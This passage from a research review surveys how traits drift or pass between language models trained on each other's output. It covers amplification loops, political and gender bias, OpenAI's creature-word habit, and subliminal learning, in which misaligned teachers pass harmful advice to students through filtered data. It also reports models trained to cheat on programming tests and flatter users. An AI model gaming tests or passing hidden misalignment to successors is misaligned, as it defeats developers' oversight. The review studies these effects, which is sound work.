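Keeping a saved copy of the original model is another way to avoid the problem, because using it as a fixed judge or resetting to it needs no new information from humans. If the copy counts as part of the system, the system's information about human values never falls below what the copy holds; otherwise, the system isn't isolated in the paper's sense. Wang and colleagues recommend periodic comparison with the original model and rollback to safe versions, and these remedies would work only because a closed system can preserve what it started with. However, they prevent agents from keeping every change they make, so a strict reading of "continuous evolution" might still conflict with safety.

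The arithmetic of selection better predicts when isolated agents would become unsafe. If their judge prefers the more harmful answer in 60 percent of mixed pairs, harmful behaviour spreads as quickly as flattery did in the example, even if rare behaviour is still sampled. Safe behaviour spreads at the same rate, despite the isolation, if the judge prefers the safer answer by the same margin.

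## Repeated training on a model's own text

Many loops have no judge. One model writes text, and the next learns to imitate it. Roe and colleagues built such a loop, planted a trait in the first model, and tested whether copying alone would make the trait grow. They evaluated more than 1,000 models and found that it rarely did. They describe the process in their title as "mostly idempotent", a mathematical term for an operation that changes nothing further when repeated. The clear exception was a version that also trained each new model to differ from the original.

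### Planted traits and plain imitation

The seven traits were "bliss" (a mystical, effusive tone), "lucky" (superstitious optimism), hopelessness, sycophancy (flattering agreement), misanthropy, pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and "misalignment", which in this experiment meant reckless financial advice, such as putting an entire work bonus into one tech start-up.

In the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) version, the loop ran as follows.

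1. A language model wrote example answers that showed the trait, and training on them turned the initial model into the seed model. Fewer than 30 examples were often enough.
2. The seed model answered open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas.
3. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the initial model on those answers.
4. The new model answered more questions, its answers trained another fresh copy, and so on.

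OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to twelve test questions for the trait and for coherence. As before, amplification means a rise of at least 15 points out of 100 in the fourth round or later.

Most traits stayed level or faded. When a four-billion-parameter model trained on 250 or 1,000 answers per round, its bliss score barely moved, and with enough seed examples the trait lasted at least 20 rounds without growing. Traits grew mainly when batches were small, and tiny changes to the setup stopped the growth. For example, the lucky trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per round, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round.

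Roe and colleagues also simulated how a model's text could reach later models through the public web. Four models wrote free-form documents from neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition", and fresh copies learned from these documents. Only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait: five amplified bliss, five pessimism about Nvidia and two misalignment. In the largest model, with 32 billion weights, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50.

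Chance may explain some of these cases. Suppose that half of a model's outputs show a trait. With 30 outputs a round, random sampling alone would typically move that share by about 18 percentage points in four rounds, which is more than the threshold for amplification. With 1,000 outputs a round, it would move by about 3 points. The comparison is rough because the judge scored how strongly a trait appeared as well as how often, but it fits the finding that larger batches kept traits stable.

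To test how repeatable the growth was, the researchers reran SFT settings that had amplified, using new random numbers. With the same seed model, 43 of 170 repeats amplified. When they also retrained the seed model, only 1 of 170 did. The second figure understates how robust amplification is, because a retrained seed model often lacked the trait and so had nothing to amplify. The seed model's score was sensitive to small changes in training. For hopelessness, 14 seed examples brought the score just past 5, and 16 brought it past 40. With the same seed model, results also differed widely between traits. Hopelessness amplified in 36 of 60 repeats, which suggests a real tendency to grow, while all the other traits together amplified in 7 of 110.

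### What growth did to the text

A high trait score did not always mean that a model favoured anything new, because the judge sometimes gave extreme scores to models whose output had broken down. In the lucky run, the score climbed close to its maximum while the answers turned into repeated luck-related emojis. Models that became more hopeless wrote "I'm sorry" over and over or repeated the question back. The misalignment documents stayed roughly grammatical but became short, repetitive insults.

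Roe and colleagues call this loss of coherence a partial shield, since a model that writes only emojis is useless and easy to spot. It did not protect against sycophancy. In the runs where sycophancy grew, the models still wrote fluent sentences while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils, though their answers became formulaic strings of compliments. Agreeing with everything may take less ability than giving hopeless but sensible advice. Sycophancy grew again in only 5 of 40 repeats with the same seed model, but it is the clearest case in the SFT experiments of a change in what a model favours rather than a breakdown.

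All of these results concern the advice a model writes in single exchanges, so they provide little evidence of how it behaves over a long task. The Nvidia test provides even weaker evidence, because its questions covered topics such as careers and road trips, and the judge scored general caution rather than views on the company.

### Preference for the newest model

Traits grew far more reliably under direct preference optimization (DPO). The first round used 100 pairs of answers, with the seed text as the chosen answer and the initial model's reply as the rejected one. Each later round used 40 to 160 questions, and the chosen answers came from the newest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Training then continued from the newest model's weights.

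For a single pair, DPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, $y^+$ is the chosen answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The expression in square brackets measures how far the model has moved towards the chosen answer, compared with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. As it grows, the training push gets weaker.

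In this loop, the reference was the model at the start of each round. The expression in brackets therefore started each round at zero, and the push started at full strength, however far the model had already moved from the original. The setting $\beta$ limits movement within a round but not the total movement over many rounds.

Under this procedure, the lucky and bliss traits rose round after round, and some runs ended at an extreme. Misanthropy rose moderately and misalignment hardly at all. Scores in early rounds were close to the initial model's, so a developer who tested only those rounds could have missed the later drift. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, though sentences became much shorter by the fourth round. One of the bliss models wrote to someone who was afraid of panicking, "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." The range of likely next words at first widened as the traits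 grew, the opposite of model collapse. It narrowed sharply only in three runs with the most aggressive settings.

When every round restarted from the initial model, growth almost disappeared. One combination of settings still raised the score, but the rise stopped after the second round. Roe and colleagues' control experiments suggest that carrying weights forward is not enough on its own to cause amplification, though their summary leans toward treating it as the cause.

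| How each round trains the model | Fresh copy of the initial model | Same weights trained further |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the last model's text | Mostly level or fading; 12 of 270 document runs grew | No growth in document runs; hopelessness grew in some SFT runs |
| Preferring the newest model's answers (DPO) | Mostly level; one exception stopped rising after round 2 | Growth across a wide range of settings |

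Growth was reliable only when weights carried over between rounds and training favored the newest model's answers. The researchers built this selection into the loop by always marking the newest model's answer as preferred, without having a user or judge compare the two answers. If the newest model is slightly more mystical than the original, every pair rewards mysticism. Growth continued even when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back, because successive models still differed in the same direction.

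The design simulates a company that keeps updating a chatbot on feedback from users who prefer each new version. This could happen, though real users sometimes dislike a new version. Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a natural candidate because people often prefer agreeable answers, but they did not test it in the DPO loop. The experiment shows how quickly a steady preference can compound, but not how often such a preference arises. A useful control would take both answers from the same model and pick the winner at random. If traits then stayed level, the preference for newer answers would be the cause.

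### Political slant in GPT-2

Before this work, the best-known evidence for amplification in language models came from GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained it on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The trained model then wrote its own version of every article by taking the headline and successive passages of the original and continuing each one for 64 tokens (words or parts of words). The next model was trained on those versions, and the process ran for ten more generations.

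Before any training on the articles, a separate classifier labelled 46.8 percent of GPT-2's output right-leaning, 47.9 percent centrist and about 5 percent left-leaning. Training on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7 percent. That share then climbed to 67.6 percent by the sixth generation and levelled off. The centrist share stayed near 35 percent during that climb, so the increase came from a fall in the left-leaning share. In one story about Donald Trump's immigration policy, "undocumented immigrant" became "illegal immigrants" in the first rewriting, and by the fourth generation the text was mostly praise of his character.

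The writing deteriorated over the same period, and by the tenth generation it was largely incoherent. Wang and colleagues argue that the slant and the deterioration are separate processes. Across 66 versions of the model, they found that the neurons that changed with the slant were mostly different from those that changed with the deterioration. This evidence is correlational. The classifier used to measure slant was also trained on real journalism, so its labels may not be meaningful for the incoherent text of later generations. The rise in slant in the earlier generations is more convincing because that text still had a readable point of view.

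The paper's findings on how to stop the slant changed between versions. In October 2024, Wang and colleagues reported that preserving some real articles in the training data worked, as did accumulating data from all earlier rounds. The later version adds a second experiment that began with only centrist articles. The model became increasingly centrist, even when real articles were preserved. Preserving one-sided articles can keep a model coherent without stopping its slant from growing.

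### Gender gaps in biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, looked for a similar effect with social bias. They trained a model with half a billion weights on 27,752 human-written biographies, in equal numbers from 28 professions. For five rounds, the model then wrote synthetic biographies and was trained on them. It wrote them either by continuing the first 30 word fragments of a real biography or by following three real examples.

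To measure bias, the researchers gave each model biographies it had not seen and asked it to choose between the person's actual profession and a related one, for example nurse or physician. They compared its accuracy for men and women in each profession and combined the differences into a single gap, in percentage points. The table shows this gap over successive rounds, starting with the model trained once on human text. The control run had one fewer round.

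| Training after the start | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies again | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Continued openings, same weights | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continued openings, fresh start each round | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Written from examples, same weights | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
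| Written from examples, fresh start each round | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

Synthetic text clearly had an effect that human text did not. The gap rose in the first round of all four synthetic runs, while the control stayed between 11 and 13. It is less clear whether the loop then reinforced itself, because much of the rise came at once and only one run, the last in the table, climbed through the fourth round without a fall. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that starting fresh each round weakens the effect. That holds for the continued openings, but for biographies written from examples, the fresh-start run ended with the larger gap.

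Some changes followed familiar stereotypes. In the run that continued openings with the same weights, the model recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses at the start and 43 points less often after five rounds. Other changes look more like noise. For fashion models, a 21-point advantage for women became a 24-point advantage for men in a single round. The combined gap does not reflect which sex the model recognises more often, so a model that becomes erratic in both directions also scores as more biased.

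Loss of ability also makes these results harder to interpret. On a general knowledge test, the run with continued openings and carried-over weights fell from 42 to 32 percent, but the control also fell, to 35 percent. The run that wrote from examples with carried-over weights dropped to 25 percent, about the rate of guessing on a four-choice test, and its gender gap shrank almost to its starting size. The model had probably lost some of the ability it needed to treat the two groups differently. Proskurina and colleagues are right that bias can rise before ability falls noticeably, as it did in the first round, but by later rounds changes in bias were hard to separate from loss of ability.

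### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement is about how large a shift must be to count as amplification. GPT-2's right-leaning share rose by 14 points after the first training on real articles, and the largest increase in the gender gap was 7 points. Neither would have counted under a 15-point rule. The scales measure different things, so the rule can't be applied exactly, but a smaller shift could easily have gone uncounted in Roe and colleagues' experiments.

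The studies also differ in where the trait came from. Roe and colleagues planted theirs with a few examples and then usually restarted from a model that had never learned them, so each new copy had to learn the trait again from text, and whatever it failed to learn was lost. By contrast, GPT-2 already produced very little left-leaning news, and the biography model already had a gender gap of 10 points before its first training on biographies. Imperfect copying weakens a planted trait but lets a model return to its existing leanings, much as chains of Bayesian learners drift towards their prior. Hopelessness doesn't fit this explanation well. The initial models scored below 5 for it, yet it grew more reliably than any other trait under SFT, mostly through repetition.

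Skills follow a similar pattern. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that trained on accumulated synthetic mathematics problems. It improved at topics it already handled well, such as money, and got worse at weaker ones, such as algebra and scheduling. When a model writes its own exercises, it tends to produce the kind it can already solve. Diagnosing the model's weak skills and generating problems for those worked better. The changes in the first model were in ability, but a model that got worse at recognising dangerous requests could appear to have changed its values.

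The method used to generate a model's training text also affects drift. Wang and colleagues had GPT-2 choose the most probable next fragment every time, so that others could reproduce the results. If a continuation has a 54 percent chance of leaning right, random sampling keeps the share of right-leaning text near 54 percent, but always choosing the most probable fragment can push it much higher by amplifying the model's slight leaning. Roe and colleagues' DPO models sampled their answers at random, which removes this source of growth and leaves the preference for the newest model as the cause.

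### Creature words at OpenAI

In the best-documented case outside the laboratory, several generations of OpenAI's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins and other small creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, explains how this happened.

OpenAI first noticed the pattern in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, but nobody found this alarming at the time.

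The creatures became much more common a few months later with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the cause. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option was "Nerdy", which instructed the model to be a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response had nearly 80 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

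Investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning, setting those with creature words against answers to the same tasks without them. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with goblins or gremlins higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked. OpenAI had wanted to reward playfulness, but the scoring also rewarded a word that often came with it.

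The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions. During training, however, creature words also became more common in answers written without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion but from a much lower base. Some of the model's answers then became training examples for later supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and frogs, though most of the mentions of frogs were legitimate.

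OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did without it. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex's standing instructions to avoid them. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reported that the instruction banned talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Users found it, and OpenAI published its explanation after the discovery drew attention, according to the article.

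This was a verbal habit, not a value, since a model that compares a software bug to a goblin still gives the same advice about the bug. The case matters because of how the habit spread. A reward in one setting strengthened it, it spread to other settings, and text containing it entered the training data of a later model. OpenAI's evidence is strongest for the first two steps. The third is plausible, but GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had traced the cause, so the faulty reward may also have acted on it directly. OpenAI didn't report a comparison model trained without the reused answers, which would show how much those answers added to the habit.

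Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to count, but OpenAI still took months to trace this habit to its source. A slight increase in flattery or in willingness to cut corners can't be found by searching for a single word.

Later work suggests that more serious behaviour can spread in the same way. Inspired by the goblin case, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 models, each under one fixed set of instructions, to mention goblins, reason briefly, agree with users' wrong answers, or cheat on programming tests. They checked how far each behaviour carried over to other instructions. It spread most when the training instructions put the model in a state close to its default character, as measured from its internal activity before training. The correlation between distance from that default and how confined a behaviour stayed to its original setting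 was 0.72 in one model family and 0.59 in the other.

An intervention supports the view that earlier training affects how widely the effects of a later reward spread. When the researchers first trained a playful persona to answer like the default one, behaviour that they taught afterwards spread more widely. Agreement with wrong answers had been 26 points more common under the training instructions than elsewhere, and this step cut the difference to about 6 points. For cheating on tests, the difference fell from about 19 points to zero. The goblin behaviour spread only slightly more. Zhao and colleagues also tested a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference persona. During reinforcement learning, it reduced cheating from 42–55 percent to at most 0.2 percent, and the models kept their gains in accuracy.

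### Models trained on each other's text

A new model trained on the public web learns from the output of many older models, including competitors' models. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, analyzed a setting in which several developers each have some private data, share some public data, and add text from everyone's models at every update. They found that a model can learn about things missing from its own data from the other models' text, but that the models also become more alike.

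Their mathematics uses a much simpler model, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Both effects arise there because, after the first exchange, each developer's estimate is a weighted mix of what everyone's private data showed. A developer whose data left a gap can fill it from the others, and under some conditions the error caused by the gap eventually disappears for all of them. If the weights in those mixes become equal, the models all give the same average answer. Another developer's text can therefore serve as an anchor at first, but it becomes less useful as the models converge, because each is then trained on text similar to its own.

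In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) tested whether one company that wrote most of the shared text would pull every other model towards its own style. They used eight small open models. In each generation, the models wrote a shared pool of 2,100 texts, and a fresh copy of each model then trained on the whole pool. Liu and Han varied the share written by one model, Microsoft's Phi-2, from one eighth, an equal share, to 90 percent.

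All the models drifted together. Over five generations with equal shares, common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand, and sentences increasingly turned into strings of loosely related words. No share of Phi-2 brought the other models closer to Phi-2's writing than equal shares did. A 90 percent share mainly slowed the drift, leaving the group after five generations about two and a half generations behind where it would otherwise have been. Liu and Han separated this difference into delay along the common path and departure from it, and delay made up 72 percent in one run and 64 percent in the other.

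Phi-2 seems to have slowed the group because its own style changed slowly when it trained mostly on its own text, so it kept adding text from an early stage of the drift to the pool. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote half the pool instead, it drifted at the usual speed and the group did not slow down. Human text also mainly slowed the drift. When it made up half the pool, the models drifted 42 percent less than in the run where Phi-2 wrote half and no human text was present, but they still moved in the same direction.

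That direction came from a setting the researchers had used to prevent repetition, which lowered the probability of any word a model had already used. The penalty fell most often on words such as "the" and "of", because they repeat most. Each generation therefore learned from text with too few of these words, then generated its own text under the same penalty. In a run without the penalty, common words instead became more frequent with each generation, and the models began to repeat themselves. The penalty selected against common words in all eight models, so their agreement with one another did not reveal the problem.

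Liu and Han studied style rather than values. Their models restarted from their original weights in each generation, which kept one supplier's influence from building up. Liu and Han suggest that models would converge on a dominant supplier only if its influence could accumulate, for instance through weights carried over between generations.

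## Values passed on through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one language model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. A model that liked owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to like owls too. OpenAI could find the goblins in its training data by searching for the word, but no such search would find the liking for owls in the numbers. If values can be passed on the same way, a developer could remove every suspicious sentence from a model's output and still pass that model's values on to the next one.

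### Number sequences and favourite animals

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) set out the usual experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*:

1. The teacher is an ordinary chat model with standing instructions to love cats and think about them all the time. It continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
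3. They train a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The student starts as a copy of the same chat model and never sees the instructions about cats.
4. They put 50 questions to the student, such as what its favourite animal is, and sample 100 answers to each.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports the result for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. After training on numbers from a teacher instructed to love cats, the model chose cats in 91.1 percent of its answers, up from 3.1 percent. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without those instructions, stayed at 2.9 percent, so training on numbers doesn't by itself explain the change. Nief and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same model, a rise from 9.5 to 39 percent. The preference can also appear when nobody asks about animals, as in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal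 Learning* (2026), which describes students that mention owls in answers to everyday questions.

In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), instructing the teacher in this way had a meaningful effect in only one of four models. It also failed when the trait was a whole claim, such as "AI is superior to humans", rather than a single animal, and most values are more like whole claims.

The signal seems to lie in small statistical patterns. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers. They then took an unbiased model's lists and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies. Students trained on these artificial lists still showed 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling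 the numbers sharply weakened the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. The trait is apparently carried by how often each number appears in some models, and mostly by the order of the numbers in others.

### Misaligned teachers

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used teachers that gave harmful advice rather than teachers with a harmless trait like a fondness for cats. They made each teacher by training an ordinary chat model on bad answers to one narrow kind of request, such as medical advice. The teacher then answered a separate set of harmless requests, and another model removed every answer that looked unsafe or incoherent. The student started from the same original chat model and was trained on the remaining answers.

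Besides SFT, the researchers tried two forms of distillation, in which the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to the next fragment of text. In one form, the student matches all the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's answers. In the other, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher supplies only the probability of each fragment the student chose. The table gives the share of test answers that were harmful but coherent for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The original model scored 6.7 percent, and the teachers averaged 83.3 percent.

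| How the student learned | From harmless requests | From maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers (SFT) | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching all the teacher's probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Writing its own answers, with the teacher scoring them | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The score counts only coherent answers, so a student that had just become incoherent would not have scored highly. Further training by itself does not seem to have weakened the model's safety habits either, because the same methods with an aligned teacher brought misaligned students back close to the original level.

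Tone could explain the results in the left-hand column, because answers to everyday requests are prose, and a filter could miss a slightly careless tone that a student would pick up. Maths leaves less room for tone, and the effect there was much weaker, even though the students saw about six times as many examples. But in one test, students learned to match a misaligned teacher's probabilities on correct answers that came with the maths problems and that the teacher had not written, and they still gave harmful answers 21.8 percent of the time.

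Filtering did no better when the student wrote the text. In a further test with a larger model, the researchers removed the student's own misaligned answers, 15 to 20 percent of the data, before it could learn from them. The student ended up as misaligned as one trained without the filter. The misalignment came from the teacher's scores, which filtering the text did not change.

Another comparison, using the larger Qwen3-14B, separates the effect of the teacher's scores from that of the training text. Students of a teacher that had learned bad medical tutoring gave harmful answers about 52 percent of the time, whether the text came from that teacher or from a model that had learned bad sports summaries. When the sports model was the teacher, the rates were 13 and 16 percent for the two sources of text. A drifted copy that grades clean text in a training loop could therefore pass on its drift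 through the grades.

### The shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen. Suppose teacher and student start from identical weights, and the teacher's weights then move by a small amount $\Delta\theta_T$ as it acquires the trait. Its outputs on the number task shift slightly too, by about $J\Delta\theta_T$, where $J$ is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student now takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, to shrink the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step is $\Delta\theta_S \approx \eta J^\top J\,\Delta\theta_T$, so

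$$\Delta\theta_T \cdot \Delta\theta_S \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\theta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The left side measures how far the student's step points in the teacher's direction. The right side is a square, so it can't be negative, whatever the task. If the teacher got its trait from a small training step, the student's step either moves the student towards that trait or leaves it where it was.

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows the effect. Suppose its number output is $a+b$, its liking for cats is $b$, and both weights start at zero. Training the teacher to like cats raises $b$ to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. Training a student to match that output raises both of its weights to a half, because they affect the output equally. The student then has half the teacher's liking for cats. If the student's number output were $a-b$ instead, the same training would lower $b$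 to minus a half, and the student would dislike cats. The numbers pass on the trait only to a model whose weights connect numbers and cats in roughly the same way.

The theorem gives the direction of the student's change but not its size. Zhang and Chen (2026), in a comparison of ordinary and quantum networks titled *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and clothing. They taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then had the student copy only the teacher's outputs for digits. A small, simple network picked up about 40 percent of the teacher's confusion, while convolutional networks, a standard design for images, picked up practically none. In the convolutional networks, what the teacher had learned about clothing barely affected how it handled digits. The proof also covers only a single step from the shared starting point. *Sustained Gradient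 Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) offers evidence that the alignment can last over many steps, but only in a small digit classifier.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give a more concrete account for language models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They argue that an instruction to love cats acts mostly like one fixed push, a *steering vector*, added to the model's internal activity. Training on the numbers teaches the student a similar push. When the researchers removed the push from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait, even though the teacher still had the cat instructions. The account also predicts that a trait won't transfer if the push can't induce it. Adding the push directly failed to induce a liking for four of the 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs),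 and students didn't learn to like those four from numbers either.

Different models represent concepts differently, so unrelated data generated by one model should have little effect on another's values. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that teacher and student must share their initial weights. Tang and colleagues showed that this claim is too strong. They trained thousands of students with varied settings and counted those that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

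| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

The result in every row is well above chance, so a shared start isn't necessary, but it makes the effect much larger. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that had also damaged the student's ability to model language.

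Self-training tends to create the conditions in which traits transmit most easily. Resetting the weights every round, as Roe and colleagues mostly did, helps keep the model close to the original, but it also returns the new model to the starting point from which it most readily picks up traits from the old version's text. Loops that keep training the same weights have a different problem, because the student starts as a copy of the teacher and already has the trait.

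### Dependence on LoRA

Most of these experiments did not train the whole student. They used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a cheap method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. For a table of weights $W_0$, the adapted version is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the add-on. The rank $r$ is the width of $B$ and the height of $A$. If $W_0$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers, and an add-on of rank 8 holds only 64,000. A small add-on can't change each part of the model separately, so it may have to fit the teacher's numbers with a broad push that brings the trait along.

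Nief and colleagues found that the effect rose and then fell as they increased the rank. Students chose cats 10.7 percent of the time at rank 2, 39 percent at rank 8 and 1.2 percent at rank 256. For other animals, the effect peaked at higher ranks. It disappeared when the researchers trained all of the student's weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect under full training in three models.

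The effect also depended on the wording around the question. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, under standing instructions that began "You are Qwen". The student chose wolves up to 50 percent of the time when the test used the same instructions, about 20 percent when the instructions called it ChatGPT, and about 13 percent when there were none. Switching off the add-on only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect for cats and eagles. A tendency that depends on the model's name in the instructions is hardly a value by the definition used here, because it doesn't hold across wordings.

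Their title claims more than the evidence now supports. They used one learning rate and 10,000 examples at every LoRA rank, so they would have missed the effect in any setup that needed a different rate or more data. Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all the weights of a Pythia model. Qwen2.5-7B also acquires the trait under full training, given a suitable learning rate and several hundred thousand number lists. LoRA is therefore not the cause, though it makes the effect much easier to produce with little data. Their criticism that the effect is sensitive to wording holds up better. It is also unclear how these findings apply to Cloud and colleagues' most consistent results, which came from OpenAI's training service, because OpenAI does not disclose the service's training method.

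### Opinions passed on through task answers

Animal preferences and reckless advice are artificial traits. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead used opinions from American surveys, and tested student models whose starting weights differed from their teachers'.

The researchers first trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to answer survey questions as one of two groups would, such as Democrats or Republicans, or groups that differed in education or religion. For each pair of groups, they picked two of these models with opposite leanings as teachers. Each teacher then answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard task sets: WinoGrande, which tests common sense; MMLU, which tests general knowledge; and GSM8K, which contains school maths problems. None of these questions requires an opinion. The researchers trained each student model on one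 teacher's answers to one task set, then gave it the survey questions.

The researchers take a student's answers that match either group's majority view and calculate the share that match the first group. They then subtract the corresponding share for a student of the opposite teacher to get a gap. Both students have had the same kind of training on the same questions, so general damage from that training should largely cancel out. The table gives average gaps in percentage points, first for survey questions that the teachers' opinion training had covered and then for questions it had not.

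| Model | Covered questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama-3.1-8B) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The average gap was positive for every student model, task set and survey topic, but it was small. On covered questions, the students' gap was 2 to 9 percent of their teachers'. Transfer was weakest to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which also lost the most ability, with its score on school maths falling from 69 to 30 percent. This is some evidence that the gaps aren't just a result of students losing ability. Transfer also depended on how the teachers had learned their opinions, and those trained with SFT and then direct preference optimization (DPO) passed on the least.

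A more awkward possibility is that the students learned a preference for certain option numbers rather than an opinion. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options for their opinion-trained models, the apparent lean usually reversed too. On WinoGrande, where answers are also numbered, two teachers with opposite leanings on religion differed by 65 points in how often they chose option 1. Religion was also the topic with the strongest transfer, and in its questions one group's majority answer had the higher number 67 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues reply that preferences also passed through MMLU, which uses letters, and through written-out maths solutions. This rules out the simplest explanation, that students copy the digits they see. But a general preference for later options could also pass through unrelated text, as a liking for cats can. Giving the students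 the survey with the options reversed would help to settle the question.

Liu and colleagues trained the students with LoRA, so the doubts about rank and data size apply here too. They also tested the students' survey answers rather than their behavior.

### Copying without growth

Traits that passed unseen from teacher to student mostly got weaker in these experiments. Askin and colleagues' student models averaged at most 71.5 percent harmful answers, compared with 83.3 percent for their teachers, and the students of the opinionated teachers kept only a small fraction of their teachers' leaning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) measured this weakening inside the model. Across 30 students with six different traits, training moved a student's internal activity about 26 percent of the way along the direction that the teacher's instructions had produced.

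In the two-weight model, the first student ended with $a$ and $b$ at a half each, so its number output is 1, the same as the teacher's. A fresh student trained on that output would also end at a half each. The first copy therefore loses the part of the trait that doesn't affect the numbers, and later copies keep the rest. If each student stops training before it fully matches its teacher, a little more of the trait is lost every round. So as long as changes stay small and each round starts with a fresh student, the theory behind subliminal learning predicts that traits will persist or decay. Roe and colleagues mostly found the same for visible traits.

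An inherited lean would grow only if something amplified it, and Liu and colleagues found one such effect when they trained models directly on opinions. When 60 percent of the answers in the training set were the Democratic ones, the resulting model sided with Democrats on 72 percent of the covered questions where it matched either party. The overshoot shrank when the researchers counted the model's full probabilities instead of only its top answer, and when they had the model reason before answering. If a developer trained the next model on such a model's top answers, a lean of a few points, inherited through maths data and too small to notice, could be enough to start the growth.

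## Models that set and grade their own training tasks

In Roe and colleagues' experiments, traits grew reliably only when training favoured one set of answers over another, and the researchers had chosen in advance which set to favour. Developers can also leave that choice to a model, and some let the model write the tasks as well. When a model grades its own answers, its preferences influence which answers training favours. Models that only write their own tasks usually have their answers checked externally, yet several studies have found that these models refuse fewer harmful requests after training.

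### Grading by written principles

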